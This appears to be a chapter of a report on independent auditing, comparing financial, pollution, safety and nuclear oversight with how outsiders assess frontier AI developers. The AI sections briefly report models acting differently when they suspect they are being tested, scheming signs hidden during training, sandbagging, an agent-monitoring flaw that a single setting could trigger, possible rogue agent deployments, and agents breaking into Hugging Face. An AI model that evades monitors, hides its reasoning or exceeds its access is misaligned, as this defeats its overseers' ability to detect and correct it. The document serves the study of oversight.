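INPO collects and circulates reports of equipment failures and mistakes at nuclear plants for the same purpose. Sharing reports works in both industries partly because one company's accident is bad for its competitors' business too. But someone still has to act on the reports. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then looked at data that the FAA could have examined before the crash, and found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other around that airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years.

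Those investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress separated from the transport department the same year it split up the AEC, and for a similar reason. The government certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so it may be partly to blame for a crash. In 1935 an airliner crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The government bureau that ran the radio beacons investigated and mainly blamed the airline and its crew, while a Senate committee blamed the bureau. Today the board cannot fine anyone or order changes. It publishes its findings, including those against the FAA, which then has 90 days to say whether it will follow the board's recommendations.

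The board relies on the companies it investigates. It has only about 400 employees, so it lets the plane's maker and the airline send engineers to help establish the facts. It keeps their lawyers and insurers out, and its own staff write the analysis. This gives Boeing, for example, some influence over investigations of its own planes, but without Boeing's engineers the board might take much longer to learn how a system was supposed to work.

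### Overseers who understand the machine

An overseer that lacks its own experts has to accept the company's explanation. Japan's regulators had to do this with TEPCO, partly because officials changed posts every few years and seldom had time to become specialists. An overseer's experts are useful only if their objections can delay a decision. The FAA had capable engineers, but the House committee found that its managers had sometimes overruled them at Boeing's request, for example over lightning protection on the 787. The AEC had similarly overruled its expert panel in 1956.

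The people who know a plant or an aircraft best have usually worked for the company that makes or runs it, and they may want to work there again. INPO uses this expertise by borrowing inspectors from rival plants, who know where to look and have a stake in the result. The NRC's resident inspectors work at the same plant every day. To protect their independence, the NRC normally moves them to another site after seven years at most, even though this means losing some of their knowledge of the plant.

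## Does inspection work when the inspected company pays for it?

The NRC's inspectors work for the government, and INPO borrows many of its inspectors from rival plants. Finance relies mostly on private firms for inspection. A company that sells shares to the public has to hire an accounting firm to audit its accounts, and it pays that firm itself. An AI developer that brought in a third-party auditor would normally pay the auditor too.

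In a financial audit, the company's managers prepare the accounts and the auditor tests them. The auditor might ask a bank to confirm a balance, count the stock in a warehouse or compare recorded sales with signed contracts. Large companies make millions of transactions a year, so auditors check samples. They give an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all important respects. A clean opinion gives outside investors some reason to rely on the managers' figures, though it does not mean that the company is well run.

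Investors want an auditor who will object when managers exaggerate profits. But managers have often had a large say in choosing the auditor, and one who objects too much may lose the client.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew that its accounting was aggressive and noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. Around the same time Carl Bass, a member of the Andersen group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, was objecting to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

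Enron had been using partnerships run by its chief financial officer to keep losses and debts out of its accounts. In November 2001 it admitted overstating its profits by nearly $600 million since 1997, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen's clients had left and the firm had stopped auditing.

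Concern for its reputation did not stop Andersen from protecting Enron. People who defend letting companies pay their auditors usually argue that it should, because an auditor sells credibility and should not risk its name for one client. Andersen took in more than $9 billion a year worldwide, and Enron's fees were well under 1% of that, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose than to gain by protecting Enron. But the standing of the partner in charge of the Enron account depended on keeping that client. A firm's reputation also suffers only if somebody discovers the false accounts, which in Enron's case took years.

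The effect of the consulting fees is less clear. In 2002 Richard Frankel and colleagues found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their earnings. The same year Mark DeFond and colleagues found that such fees did not make auditors less willing to warn that a client might go out of business. Even without consulting work, Andersen would have had $25 million a year in audit fees to lose.

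### Inspecting the auditors

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. It made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, and it required audit firms to replace the partner in charge of each audit every five years. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, wanted companies to be required to change audit firms regularly as well. Congress did not require this, and companies still pay for their own audits.

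The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. Most of its money comes from a fee that public companies must pay even if they dislike its findings. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and check whether the firm gathered enough evidence for its opinions. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. It publishes the faults it finds in particular audits without naming the clients, but keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

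For years, some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways from those that refuse, so inspection may not explain the whole difference.

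Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) used differences in when the board's inspections reached audit firms and companies. They found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor had come under inspection, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. But investors can trust figures that are wrong, and Lamoreaux's measures reflect what the auditors did more directly.

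Between 2015 and 2017, partners at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, got hold of confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. The lists came from people who worked for the board or had just left it. KPMG staff then went back over some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating by staff on internal training exams.

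The board is now in a weaker position. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan. Its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026. He had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young (EY), another of the four largest firms, as Bramwell (2026) notes in *Logothetis 'Deeply Honored' to Be Chosen to Lead PCAOB*. He wants inspectors to use the audit firms' own internal assessments to find the riskiest audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). That could let the board inspect more audits, but a firm's assessment will not reveal problems that the firm has missed or wants to hide.

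Logothetis has been frank about the board's standing. At a meeting in Paris, he asked people from the largest audit firms how the directors who hire them deal with the board. One replied that those directors had "tuned out the PCAOB" (CFO Brew, *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem*). In August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

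CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that there is reason to suspect that PCAOB inspectors are under pressure to overlook faults at the largest firms. It quotes a law firm as saying there has "never been a better time" for audit firms to challenge findings. The suspicion is hard to test. At the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with serious gaps in the evidence had already fallen from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024, under the PCAOB's previous board. If it falls again, investors, who see only the percentage, will not be able to tell whether the audits have improved or the inspectors have become more lenient.

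### Credit ratings that the borrower buys

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. The agencies then began charging the companies that issue the bonds, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

The agencies switched at different times, so researchers could see the effect of the change. Moody's began charging issuers for corporate bond ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang and colleagues (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. The gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, because it had raised its ratings.

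Before 2008 the conflict was worse for securities made from home loans than for ordinary bonds. A few banks produced most of these securities and could take their business to whichever agency offered the best rating. An agency often earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities given that rating that year, according to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis.

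Honest mistakes explain some of this. The agencies' models assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide at once, and many people with no fees at stake believed the same. Other evidence points to the fees. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

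### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

European countries tightened their audit rules after the financial crisis. From 2016, the European Union limited the non-audit services that auditors could sell to listed clients and made those companies change audit firms, generally after ten years, though countries could allow longer. Germany also set up a new public body to oversee auditors.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. The money was supposed to be in Asian bank accounts managed by a trustee. For several years EY relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard instead of confirming the balances directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash. Asking the bank is one of the most basic checks in auditing. EY said it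 had been the victim of an elaborate fraud, and it eventually refused to approve the 2019 accounts.

Public authorities did no better than the auditors. After the *Financial Times* published evidence of false accounting at Wirecard, the German financial regulator responded in 2019 by temporarily banning investors from betting against the company's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. In 2023 the auditors' overseer fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies such as listed firms and banks. Limits on consulting could not have helped much here, because the auditors' main failure was omitting an obvious check.

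### A fair test in Gujarat

These scandals suggest that a company corrupts an audit by paying the auditor, but they cannot prove it, because nobody knows what Enron's or Wirecard's auditors would have reported if someone else had chosen and paid them. Duflo and colleagues answered the equivalent question for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 Gujarat had made certain highly polluting factories hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the factory's waste water and chimneys, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, often less than the measurements alone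 would have cost. Factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. At such prices, some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile mills. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half to have their audits under new rules in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
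- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

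The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, adjusting for how much that pollutant normally varies, and averaging the results. An auditor whose readings matched the backchecks would score zero.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the college engineers also visited some of those factories, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual conditions in both groups.

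| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of legal readings in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

("Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

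Where factories chose their auditors, the auditors reported that 93% of the soot and dust readings were within the legal limit. The engineers found that 59% were over it. The auditors' invented figures clustered just below the limit, where they would look believable and attract little attention. Some of the engineers' readings were much lower than the auditors' figures, which makes sense if the auditors were writing down a safe number instead of measuring.

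The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firms reported higher pollution where the factory had neither chosen nor paid them. This shows that the improvement did not come simply from better auditors taking over the work.

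### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Simple arithmetic suggests why the parts would work better together. Let *B* be the future business that an auditor gains from a false report, *p* the chance of getting caught, and *L* the loss if caught. Lying is profitable when *B* is greater than *p* × *L*. With invented figures of $1,000 for *B* and $10,000 for *L*, lying is profitable unless the chance of getting caught is at least 10%. Random assignment reduces *B*, because a factory cannot reward the auditor by hiring it again. If *B* falls to $200, a 2% chance is enough to deter the lie. Backchecks raise *p*, and a decent fee raises *L*, because an auditor who is struck off then loses more.

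Each part would be weak alone. Without backchecks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. Even with backchecks, they could still gain from a reputation for leniency if they were not assigned at random. There is also some direct evidence on the accuracy bonus and the backchecks. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which gave auditors a stronger reason to stop understating their readings. When an engineer had recently backchecked one of an audit firm's clients, the firm's reports on factories under the old rules also became more accurate, perhaps because the auditors realised that someone might check those reports too.

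### Did the air and water get cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories themselves. Factories under the new rules polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary), with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.4. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because those factories had long records of violations, so the readings were probably real.

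The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories had made the cuts and many remained over the limit afterwards. This fits the way the regulator used its powers, which gave the worst polluters the most to fear from an honest report. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its electricity more than 70% of the time. For pollution less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

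Another experiment that the same researchers ran in Gujarat at the same time supports this reading. The regulator's own staff visited a randomly chosen group of factories about twice as often as usual, but Duflo and colleagues reported in 2018 that this did little to reduce average pollution. The regulator had already been sending inspectors to the factories it suspected most, so the extra visits mostly found violations it did not consider worth a heavy penalty.

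The new audit rules seem to have been worth the money. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the rules cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. They also warn that two years is a short time, and that backcheckers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random in 2015, which suggests that it found the results convincing.

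### Safety inspectors whom the state sends

A simpler remedy is to have public officials inspect companies. California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency did not pick. The companies did not hire the inspectors or pay for the visits, and the inspectors could fine them.

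The inspected workplaces had about 9% fewer injuries afterwards, and the cost of their workers' injury claims was 26% lower. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the researchers had found no sign of harm to the businesses' survival, sales or credit ratings, or to employment and wages. Companies often say that inspections destroy jobs, and although a study of this size could have missed a small effect, a large loss of jobs would probably have shown up.

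The cost of injuries fell more than their number, which suggests that inspected companies had not mainly stopped reporting cuts and bruises. Such underreporting should have reduced the number more than the cost. The three researchers later studied a federal programme that targeted workplaces with unusually high injury rates and chose some of them at random for inspection. They estimated that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9%.

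The effect is worthwhile but modest. Inspectors who had every reason to be honest still prevented less than a tenth of the injuries. The Gujarat auditors cut false reporting by far more, but false reports are easier to reduce than accidents because an auditor can stop lying immediately.

### Responsible Care before and after certification

The American chemical industry tried to police itself without either kind of inspector. In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% ten years earlier, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's trade association had responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all of its roughly 180 members had to join.

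According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the programme set out more than 100 management practices, such as having a plan for continually reducing waste, but members chose their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the rules but had never done so.

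King and Lenox used government data on toxic emissions up to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies. Members were dirtier than other companies in the same line of business when the programme began. They then cleaned up no faster than non-members, and in some of the analyses they were slower. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large improvements that the programme had not caused.

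Membership may have worked as what King and Lenox call a smoke screen. When every company can display the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell which companies are careful, and careless companies have the most to gain from joining. King and Lenox contrast this with INPO, whose members knew that a government regulator could shut their plants.

Later research produced one result that was worse for the programme and one that was much better.

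| Study | What it compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Pollution at members' and other companies' plants, 1988–2001 | About 16% more at members' plants than at comparable ones |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Accidents at members' and other companies' plants, 1988–2001 | 3 fewer a year per 100 plants (a 69% drop) by one method, 0.7 fewer by another |
| Vidovic and colleagues | Pollution before and after members had to get outside certification | No detectable effect of certification |
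| Li and colleagues | Accidents before and after certification | No detectable effect of certification |

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found that membership made pollution worse, even after they tried to account for the fact that companies with more to hide may be keener to join. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the same two economists found that membership made plants safer. Both of their estimates show an improvement in safety, but they differ more than fourfold, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

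Self-interest could reconcile these findings. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its staff and gets on the news, so the company has good reason to prevent one and might welcome advice from other members on how to do it. Ordinary pollution mostly harms other people and attracts little attention. If this explanation is right, companies can be trusted to share methods for avoiding disasters that would ruin them, but trusted much less to control harms to outsiders.

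From 2005, members had to get certification from an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, could not detect any effect of this requirement on emissions at 821 plants, although the evidence from Gujarat might suggest it would help. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at more than 1,100 plants.

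The new certificates differed from the reformed audits in Gujarat in two important ways. The companies hired the certifiers, and the certifiers checked whether a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety work, not how much it polluted. A company could have excellent procedures for setting targets and set easy ones. But this kind of certification can still be useful. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that American plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, had reduced their pollution more than other plants had. Those companies also paid their certifiers, but they had volunteered for certification and may already have intended to improve.

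### Other ways to pay

In every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, apart from their own experiment, the inspected party hired its auditor directly. Several arrangements can weaken the link between a company's money and the auditor's findings, but each leaves some pressure on the auditor.

| Who picks and pays | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors pick, the company pays | American financial audits since 2002 | The directors may not want bad news either |
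| The company picks, and pays before it sees the result | Mortgage ratings under a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general | The company avoids auditors known to be strict |
| The people who rely on the result pick and pay | Credit ratings before about 1970 | Too few people pay, because they can share the result |
| Someone else picks, a central fund pays | The Gujarat experiment | Whoever runs the fund may be biased, or assign auditors who don't know the business |
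| The state employs the inspectors | Workplace safety in California | Politicians can cut the budget or tell inspectors to go easy |

Reputation can help too. In a concentrated market, a well-known auditor has more to lose from a scandal, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But four firms audit most of the world's large companies, and having well-known auditors did not prevent the scandals at Enron and Wirecard.

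Congress came close to trying a central system for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a public board assign an agency to give each new mortgage security or similar product its first rating. The agencies objected that they would have less reason to do good work if customers came to them anyway. That is a fair worry about random assignment, and one answer is to use backchecks and bonuses, as Gujarat did. The final law told the SEC to study the problem, but the SEC has not adopted the system, and the borrower still usually pays for the rating.

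Brundage and colleagues similarly call for urgent work on ways to pay AI auditors without making them dependent on the company, for standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where more than 30 audit firms competed for several hundred similar factories. There are only a few frontier AI companies, and few outside organisations can assess them well. An auditor may also need months to learn how a company works, so appointing a new one every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for cases like this. Even with only three qualified auditors, a company that could not choose among them or dismiss one early would have less power over what they wrote.

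### Soot, injuries and rarer disasters

The engineers in Gujarat could prove an auditor wrong because they measured the same chimney with the same equipment, and the law set a limit of 150 milligrams of soot and dust per cubic metre. In California, everyone agreed that a crushed hand was an injury. Some claims about AI, such as a model's refusal rate, are nearly as easy to check. For such claims, the evidence supports taking the choice of auditor and the fee out of the company's hands and repeating some of the auditor's work without warning.

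This kind of study is much less help with rare catastrophes. Levine and colleagues could detect a 9% fall in injuries because injuries are common. If each of the 409 uninspected workplaces instead had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, the group would have about four disasters on average over ten years. If inspections halved the risk, the inspected group would have about two, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers studying AI would have the same problem, made worse by having only a handful of companies to study instead of 818 workplaces.

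Without agreed limits to enforce, an AI auditor could still check whether a company follows its own safety framework. That would be closer to certifying a Responsible Care member than to measuring soot against an agreed limit, because the company would have written the standard as well as paid for the audit.

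## How much can outsiders find out about an AI developer?

Even a financially independent auditor may rely on the company it audits for evidence. EY's audits of Wirecard went wrong partly because EY relied on documents from the company and its trustee. An AI company holds nearly all the evidence about how it trains, tests and uses its models. Outsiders can try its products and read what it publishes, but they usually need its permission to learn much more.

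### What each kind of access can answer

The simplest way to assess a model is to send it requests and study the answers. This requires only black-box access, meaning that the assessor cannot see how the model produces those answers. White-box access lets the assessor examine the model's weights and inner workings, and gray-box access falls in between. An assessor may also get to see material about the company.

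| What the assessor can see | What it can help to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Will the model help with something dangerous? | Whether a more skilled user could get more out of it |
| Its written reasoning, and versions without safeguards | Does it notice that it is being tested? What could it do if the safeguards failed? | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
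| Its weights and inner workings | Is it hiding an ability? Could someone retrain it to misbehave? | How the company uses it |
| Training records | Did bad behaviour appear during training and then vanish from view? | Who knew, and what they did about it |
| Internal reports, incident logs and board minutes | What did managers know when they made a decision? | Anything that nobody wrote down |
| Staff | How do people make decisions in practice? | What they are afraid to say |

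At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. Queries alone can mislead evaluators, because a model may answer differently depending on who it believes is asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 report of this behaviour by the nonprofit lab Transluce. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI lab employees. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

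Training records can reveal problems that tests of the released model might miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Apollo Research about scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. Signs of scheming can increase during training and then disappear, because the model stops spelling out its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently.

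Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. He said an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none.

### Why testing a model says little about the company

An auditor who assesses a model correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. The auditor may examine only the company's best-behaved model. The company may add a tool or loosen a filter soon after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of a larger system of agents. A company may also protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that thieves could run the model without safeguards.

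In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic, trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single setting caused an agent's activity to be mislabelled, making it much less likely to be monitored. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left the work of some subordinate agents unmonitored. Querying Claude from outside would not have revealed either problem.

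Assessors learn even less from model tests about how a company makes decisions. A score below a danger threshold does not show what managers would have done with a score above it. One company might have cancelled the launch, while another might have rerun the test until the model passed. To tell them apart, an assessor has to find cases where the result was unwelcome and see what the company did.

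### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 make explicit how much an auditor is taking on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor assumes | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | What the company says is mostly true | $300,000–$600,000 |
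| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; gray-box access, test logs, incident records and interviews | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access, and authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
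| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Very little, for example that well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaw | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates are loose guesses. Only AAL-1 was achievable when they wrote, and they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect secrets. With large investments, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-4 is for situations in which trusting the company at all would be too risky, such as an agreement between the United States and China that each side wants to verify.

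### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company says that it tested a model before release and that the model's hacking ability fell below the company's danger threshold.

At AAL-1, the auditor could spend three weeks running its own hacking tests. If the model did badly, that would support the claim. But the auditor would largely have to take the company's word for how the company ran its own tests and whether it had supplied the model it meant to release.

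An AAL-2 auditor could repeat some of the company's tests, compare the dates in the logs with the release date, and check that customers were getting the model that was tested. It could look for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. It could discover that the company had run ten tests and reported only the seven with reassuring results. However, it would see only samples. If a company made 200 safety decisions in a year and broke its own rules in five, an auditor who examined a random 20 would miss all five about 59% of the time. If the company chose the 20, it could leave out all five.

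With AAL-3 access, the auditor could follow every major training run and read internal messages about safety, so it could establish that the company had not trained a stronger version and quietly skipped the test. The company could still fool the auditor by tampering with the monitoring. AAL-4 tries to rule this out by having the auditor check the hardware and records for tampering, arrive without warning, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power.

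Even an AAL-4 audit could not establish that the threshold was set at the right level. An auditor could compare it with the law or with other companies' thresholds, but a comparison with other companies would not reveal the mistake if the whole industry had set its thresholds too high.

Even experts with extensive access may disagree about whether a model is below a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, since an early warning should come before the danger does. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and a lot of other unpublished data. An outsider with only the public version would have had much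 less evidence.

### What outside evaluators have found

Government evaluators at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues say these evaluators have found problems that developers then fixed. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. Combined with another technique, the flaws would have let an attacker take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

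These are real improvements in safety, and a company's own testers had missed the flaws. But the public mostly hears about such cases from the company, which has more reason to announce a problem it has fixed than one it hasn't.

METR's reviews include less flattering findings. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October, among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic shared drafts of its report and supplied further evidence when METR asked for it, but METR warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that was trying to game the review. The next spring, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. The risk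 could still have been low, but part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the small sample and the framing of the questions made it nearly worthless as a guide to the overall risk.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. This let METR reach a conclusion about all four companies that none of them could have reached about the others. It judged that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make such a deployment hard to shut down, though it expected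 that to change within months.

### Working with the company's permission

METR was unusually open about the compromises behind that report. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project without METR telling the public. Companies could also redact private details, and METR disclosed this only if it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR wrote that its need for good relationships with companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary good practice, but an evaluator that worries about being invited back may require stronger evidence for criticism than for praise.

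The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' industry group, says outside assessments can help confirm safety claims and add expertise, but recommends them "where appropriate". This leaves the companies a lot of discretion. If a company decides what is appropriate, it can invite assessors when it expects favourable findings.

A developer can also set the boundaries of an investigation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company twice invited them back to answer questions and fill gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which were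 so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth around $400,000.

The investigators could describe the agents' behaviour in detail, and a company that wanted to hide everything would not have let them back in. But they could not query the main model involved, as Charnock and colleagues note. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, so METR's work does not assess whether OpenAI responded well. METR also admitted that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

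### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies permanently, and Sam Altman then made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

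Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in narrow categories the two sides defined in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models work. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

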